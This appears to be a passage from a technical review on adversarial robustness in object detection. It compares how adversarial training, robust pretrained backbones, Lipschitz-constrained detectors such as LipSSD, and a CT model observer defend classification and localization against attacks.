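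The direct test that takes the least compute would extend Dong and colleagues' batch experiment to three kinds of image: clean images, classification attacks and localization attacks. After a few steps of training on each kind, one would measure both losses on new images of all three kinds. If the tasks compete, training on classification attacks should raise the loss on localization attacks, and vice versa. If the competition is only between clean and adversarial images, training on either attack should lower the loss on the other but raise it on clean images.

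This test concerns the weights, so it would miss a joint attack that is weak because the classification and localization gradients cancel at the pixels. Detecting that requires a training experiment that independently varies the attack and the share of clean images in each batch. The attack would be the joint one, the stronger of the two single-task attacks, or one of those two chosen at random. The clean share would range from none to half. All the detectors should start from the same weights. The random choice would show whether any benefit comes merely from varying the attack.

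If directional conflict is the main problem, separate attacks should beat joint ones at every share of clean images, including zero. If clean and adversarial images compete, the choice of attack should matter little, and adding clean images should raise clean mAP and lower robust mAP. The two effects may also interact, so that separate attacks help only when clean images are present. Training a version of the detector to classify objects in given boxes, with no localization loss, would show how much of the trade-off remains with a single task.

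The final tests would need small attack steps with gradients through the entire detector, since larger steps hid RobustDet's weakness. They should also score labels and boxes separately. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) provide metrics for this in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. They also found that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims, such as moving boxes and changing labels, gave more robustness than training on any single attack. Competition with clean images doesn't by itself predict that result, but conflict between the tasks isn't needed to explain it, because a mixture prepares the detector for more kinds of attack.

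## Studies in which protecting shared features protects both tasks

An attack on either of a detector's losses has to work through the backbone. If the backbone's features hardly change when the pixels do, neither loss can rise much, whatever the angle between the two task gradients. To put this more exactly, suppose that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the features by at most $K\|\delta\|$. Suppose also that a change in the features raises the classification loss by at most $k_c$ times its size and the localization loss by at most $k_l$ times its size. Then

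$$\Delta L_{cls} \le k_c K \|\delta\|, \qquad \Delta L_{loc} \le k_l K \|\delta\|$$

Halving $K$ halves both limits, but the benefit can disappear if training makes the layers after the backbone more sensitive, which raises $k_c$ or $k_l$. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether both tasks gain in practice, and both tasks gained in four quite different studies.

### Starting from a robust backbone

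Most detectors start from a backbone pretrained to classify images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In adversarial pretraining, the backbone is trained on attacked versions of those photographs, so it is robust before the layers that place boxes are added.

Li and colleagues argue that such a backbone is essential for a robust detector. They start from one and fine-tune the detector with adversarial training, without changing the detector's structure. They report much better robustness than earlier methods achieved. The study first appeared in 2023, and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* published it in 2025.

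The amount of data is one plausible reason the backbone matters so much. ImageNet has more than 70 times as many images as the PASCAL VOC training set, and robust features probably take more data to learn than ordinary ones. Zhang and Wang's detectors started from random weights, so they had to learn their robust features from PASCAL VOC alone.

Changing the backbone also tests whether conflicting task gradients limit robustness. If they do, stronger-of-two training should still beat joint training after the backbone has improved. In Li and colleagues' pairs of detectors with robust backbones, the two methods differed by at most 1.4 points. The conflict may still exist in these detectors, but avoiding it in the training attack made little difference.

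### Robustness inherited from a classifier

Awais and colleagues asked how much robustness a detector can inherit without adversarial training of its own. Swapping in a robust backbone alone added almost none. It raised their RetinaNet's mAP under a ten-step classification attack from 0.01% to 0.39%, while clean mAP fell from 64.8% to 59.6%.

Awais and colleagues attribute the failed swap to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability while learning a new task. Training a detector on clean images reinforces any feature that helps on them, including fragile ones. In the failed swap, training had updated three of the backbone's four blocks of layers. When they varied this number, retraining more blocks lowered robustness and raised clean mAP. They settled on retraining one block or none.

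Detector training usually freezes the running averages in the backbone's batch normalization layers, so they still reflect the dataset the backbone was first trained on. Updating them on PASCAL VOC also raised mAP under the classification attack from 10.2 to 20.3, and clean mAP from 64.1 to 67.1.

A second version of the method adds two things. An imitation loss keeps the backbone's features close to those of a frozen copy, and the last 20 of the 50 training epochs (passes through the data) use one-step attacks on the classification loss. The table gives mAP in percent with ε = 8, next to two of the SSD results that the paper uses for comparison:

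| Detector and training | Clean | A_cls, 1 step | A_loc, 1 step | A_cls, 10 steps | A_loc, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, robust backbone, clean images only | 67.1 | 49.8 | 58.1 | 20.2 | 35.8 |
| RetinaNet, with late classification attacks | 64.8 | 53.4 | 59.3 | 25.2 | 41.9 |
| SSD, ordinary training | 75.2 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| SSD, stronger of two, fast | 46.6 | 31.1 | 41.8 | 22.1 | 35.1 |

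The detector in the first row scored 35.8 under the localization attack, about the same as an SSD with stronger-of-two training, even though neither its backbone's pretraining nor its own training had used an attack on box placement. The late classification attacks then raised its score by 6.1 points under the localization attack and 5.0 points under the classification attack.

The comparison with SSD is inexact. The paper labels every row as RetinaNet, but the scores for the earlier methods are identical to those that Chen and colleagues published for SSD. Also, only the new method's detectors had a robust backbone, so the table can't show whether separate or capped attacks would still help once the backbone is robust. It is also unclear how much the imitation loss contributes, because Awais and colleagues got similar results with the three weights they tried and report no run with a weight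 of zero in that comparison.

On MS-COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the version without adversarial training scored 12.1 under the ten-step classification attack and 24.6 under the localization attack. Training with the late classification attacks raised these scores to 15.3 and 25.3, so the extra protection for localization nearly vanished on the harder dataset. Clean mAP fell from 41.5 to 35.6.

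The drop from 53.4 under one-step attacks to 25.2 under ten-step attacks on PASCAL VOC suggests that some of the protection works only against weak attacks. The results show no sign of severe gradient masking, though. If the RetinaNet's own gradients had been useless to an attacker, attacks transferred from another model could have done more damage than direct ones, but those built on a Faster R-CNN left the RetinaNet at 57.6 for classification and 60.9 for localization.

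### Limiting how fast the features can change

Lébé and colleagues protect the features by design instead of by training on attacks. They control the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. The constant $K$ in the bound above is the backbone's Lipschitz constant.

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants. Three layers that can each double a change can together multiply it by as much as eight, so constants even slightly above 1 can compound quickly in a deep network. LipSSD, a version of SSD, keeps nearly every layer's constant at 1 by forcing each layer's weight matrix to be close to orthogonal, meaning that the matrix rotates its inputs without stretching or shrinking them. Capping the stretch alone would also give a constant of 1, but the layers could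 then shrink some signals, and the gradients needed for training would fade.

One pooling layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3, which only rescales the overall limit. The head that predicts box offsets is unconstrained because researchers don't yet know how well Lipschitz networks handle regression. LipSSD therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on how far a box can move. If it withstands localization attacks better than SSD, the most likely reason is that the box head receives constrained features.

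A looser version, SLipSSD, multiplies the output of each convolution by a factor that depends on its numbers of inputs and outputs. This raises the Lipschitz constant and recovers some clean mAP. Lébé and colleagues also built LipFCOS from FCOS, a one-stage detector without default boxes. Besides PASCAL VOC and KITTI, they used LARD, a set of simulated landing approaches in which the only objects are runways. None of the detectors in the table trained on attacked images, and the attacks took 40 steps:

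| Dataset and budget | Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 | 36.9 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
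| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| LARD, 1 | FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| LARD, 1 | LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 |

Tightening the constraint raised scores under both the classification and localization attacks every time. On PASCAL VOC, the score rose by 30.6 points under the localization attack and 14.8 under the classification attack, even though only the classification head is constrained. For LipFCOS on LARD, the gain was larger for classification (51.1 points) than for localization (35.2).

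These budgets limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so they are not directly comparable with ε = 8. Spread evenly over the 270,000 values of an SSD input, a length of 3 changes each value by about 1.5 levels out of 255, while a change of 8 levels at every value has a length of about 16. On the larger KITTI and LARD images, a length of 1 is about a seventh of a level per value. An attacker can concentrate a Euclidean budget on a few pixels, so these conversions are inexact, but the attacks in the table are small. LipSSD does degrade gradually on KITTI. When the budget rose from 1 to 3, its score under the localization attack fell from 70.4 to 48.9, while SSD's fell from 27.5 to 7.0.

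Lébé and colleagues also combined the constraint with stronger-of-two training and tested with a budget of 5 on PASCAL VOC:

| Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | DAG | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, stronger of two, with batch normalization | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| SSD, stronger of two, without it | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, clean images only | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 13.6 |
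| SLipSSD, stronger of two | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 53.7 |

The constrained detector did slightly worse than the best SSD against the two attacks used in training, and better against attacks it had not trained on. The largest gain, 15.3 points, came under the mislabelling attack from Chow and colleagues' *TOG*. That attack also targets class labels, so the lower score under the ordinary classification attack doesn't mean the constraint made labels less robust in general.

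The detectors in the first two rows both trained with stronger-of-two selection, but the one without batch normalization scored 9.3 points higher under the classification attack, 8.4 higher under the localization attack, and 17.5 higher in clean mAP. Part of the difference may come from a change of optimizer. The comparison is still relevant to the dispute over training attacks, because the gains are roughly as large as those Zhang and Wang attributed to avoiding the task conflict, and they came without any change in how the attacks treat the two tasks.

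### A classification setting that shifts localization robustness

The most suggestive LipSSD experiment changes a single number in the classification loss. If $f(x)$ stands for the class scores before they become probabilities and CE for the cross-entropy, the modified loss is

$$L_{cls}^{\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{CE}\left(\tau f(x),\, y\right)$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature. It controls how far apart the scores of the right and wrong classes must be before training loses interest in an example. With two classes and a margin of 2 between their scores, the gradient on the scores has a size of $1/(1+e^{2\tau})$. That is 0.12 for $\tau = 1$ and about two billionths for $\tau = 10$. A low temperature therefore keeps pushing the margin up on examples that the detector already classifies correctly. Since a Lipschitz limit makes large margins hard to produce from small differences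 between images, the network has to rely on differences that a small perturbation can't erase.

Lébé and colleagues trained several SLipSSDs with different temperatures and found that temperature also affected robustness under the localization attack, even though the localization loss contains no temperature. With a budget of 3, a lower temperature gave lower clean mAP and higher mAP under attack. The same trade-off appeared under an attack that makes objects vanish.

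They suggest that the temperature may change which features the backbone learns. If a low temperature favours features that stay informative under attack, the box head would receive those features too. They note that this agrees with Li and colleagues' findings about the backbone.

A more mundane explanation is also possible, and it applies to the mAP scores in the backbone experiments too. Localization attacks damage labels as well as boxes, as Zhang and Wang found on an undefended SSD. A detector with larger class margins will keep more of its labels under a localization attack, so its mAP will rise even if the boxes move as far as before. Measuring the average IoU of the attacked boxes at each temperature, regardless of their labels, would separate the two explanations. If the overlap also improved at low temperatures, the features would be the better explanation.

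### A CT network that scores the tasks separately

Balli and colleagues avoided this problem by counting failures of the two tasks separately. They attacked a model observer, a program that hospitals use in place of human readers when looking for the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable CT scans.

The network comes from Valeri, Bartolucci and colleagues (2023), in *UNet and MobileNet CNN-based model observers for CT protocol optimization*. They scanned a plastic block with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide that barely stand out from the background. Thirty radiologists and medical physicists each viewed 1,000 images. For each image, they rated their confidence that an insert was present, from 0 to 3, and marked its position. The network learned to reproduce both the ratings and the positions.

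The model is a U-Net. Its encoder compresses the image, its decoder expands it again, and four skip connections pass encoder features directly to the decoder. The confidence score comes from the end of the encoder. The decoder produces a heatmap that peaks at the predicted centre of the insert.

The adversarial training gives each task its own attack and its own loss, half of it on clean images:

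$$\bar{L}_{cls} = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{cls}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{cls}(x_{cls}), \qquad \bar{L}_{loc} = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{loc}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{loc}(x_{loc})$$

In one experiment, Balli and colleagues used only the first formula and left the localization loss on clean images. This tests the effect of shared features more cleanly than any of the detector experiments, because stronger-of-two training directly trains the detector to place boxes on images attacked through the classification loss. Here the decoder was not trained to localize on attacked images, so any gain in localization had to come through the encoder features it shares with the classifier.

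Localization did improve. The one-step attacks used budgets given as fractions of the normalized pixel range. If that range runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 levels out of 255, and ε = 8 corresponds to 0.031. The success rates were:

- Before adversarial training, classification attacks succeeded increasingly often between budgets of 0.002 and 0.05, up to about 75% of the time. Localization attacks succeeded about 25% of the time at small budgets and 42% at moderate ones, and nearly always at a budget of 1, which destroys the image.
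- After adversarial training on classification alone, classification attacks almost never succeeded up to a budget of about 0.01. Their success rate then climbed to about 60% at 0.1, and beyond 0.2 the training made no difference. Localization attacks also succeeded less often than before, mainly between 0.001 and 0.1.
- Adding the localization term lowered the success of localization attacks further, while resistance to one-step classification attacks held.

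The network's defence of classification was almost complete only at budgets up to about a third of the equivalent of ε = 8, although both tasks still benefited somewhat at budgets beyond ε = 8.

Adversarial training caused no statistically significant drop in the network's agreement with the human readers. This is unusual, since detectors nearly always lose clean mAP, but the task is also unusually simple, with at most one round object per image on an almost uniform background.

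Like a detector, the network has two losses on a shared encoder. But it has no object categories, and its confidence score is closer to YOLO's objectness than to a class label. It predicts a centre but no width or height, and does not need default boxes or non-maximum suppression. Finding the peak of a heatmap is more like classifying each pixel as centre or not than like regressing four offsets. This may make the network's two tasks more compatible than a detector's. The study is good evidence that robustness can spread through shared features, but only indirect evidence about how much would reach a detector's boxes.

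### Shared gains and remaining conflict

Two tasks can both become more robust while their gradients conflict as much as before. In the three-pixel example, $g_c = (3, -1, 2)$ and $g_l = (-1, 2, 1)$. If a better backbone halves both gradients, the single-task attacks raise their own losses by 3 and 2 instead of 6 and 4, so both tasks are twice as robust. The joint attack raises the total loss by 3 instead of 6, which is still 40% less than the separate attacks' combined 5, because the angle between the gradients hasn't changed.

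In the CT study, classification and localization attacks seem to exploit partly different patterns, even though defending the network against one helps against the other. Balli and colleagues compared 93 texture and intensity statistics between original and attacked images. Successful one-step classification attacks raised one texture statistic, which measures asymmetry in how neighbouring grey levels combine, by about 35%. Localization attacks hardly changed that statistic but lowered another, related to the sizes of uniform patches, by about 17%.

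The results for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest effective change, also leave open the possibility that protecting localization weakens classification. After adversarial training, the attack's success rate was 7.3% with classification-only training and 12.5% with the localization term added. The paper doesn't state which task the attack behind the second figure targeted. If it targeted localization, the figure is another success for the training. If it targeted classification, adding the localization term made classification somewhat less robust, a mild case of parameter competition. The difference of 5.2 percentage points is about three times the larger of the two reported margins of error (0.3 and 1.7), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

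The choice of training attack also mattered in Awais and colleagues' experiment with a robust backbone, where training on classification attacks worked better than training on joint ones. Li and colleagues found small differences, but this doesn't contradict Awais and colleagues' result, because they compared joint training with training on the stronger of the two attacks, not with training on classification attacks alone.

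All these studies measure improvement over a less protected network, so they don't measure how much robustness a network loses by sharing features between tasks. Measuring that would require training three networks with the same encoder: one that only classifies, one that only localizes, and one that does both. Each would get adversarial training against attacks on its own losses. If the shared network resisted each attack as well as the matching single-task network did, any remaining conflict would be harmless. If it did worse on both, the tasks would be competing despite their joint gains over an undefended network. Valeri and colleagues built a version of their model observer from two separate networks, one per task, but with a different design from the U-Net. Nobody has published the adversarial comparison, either for CT images or for an object detector.
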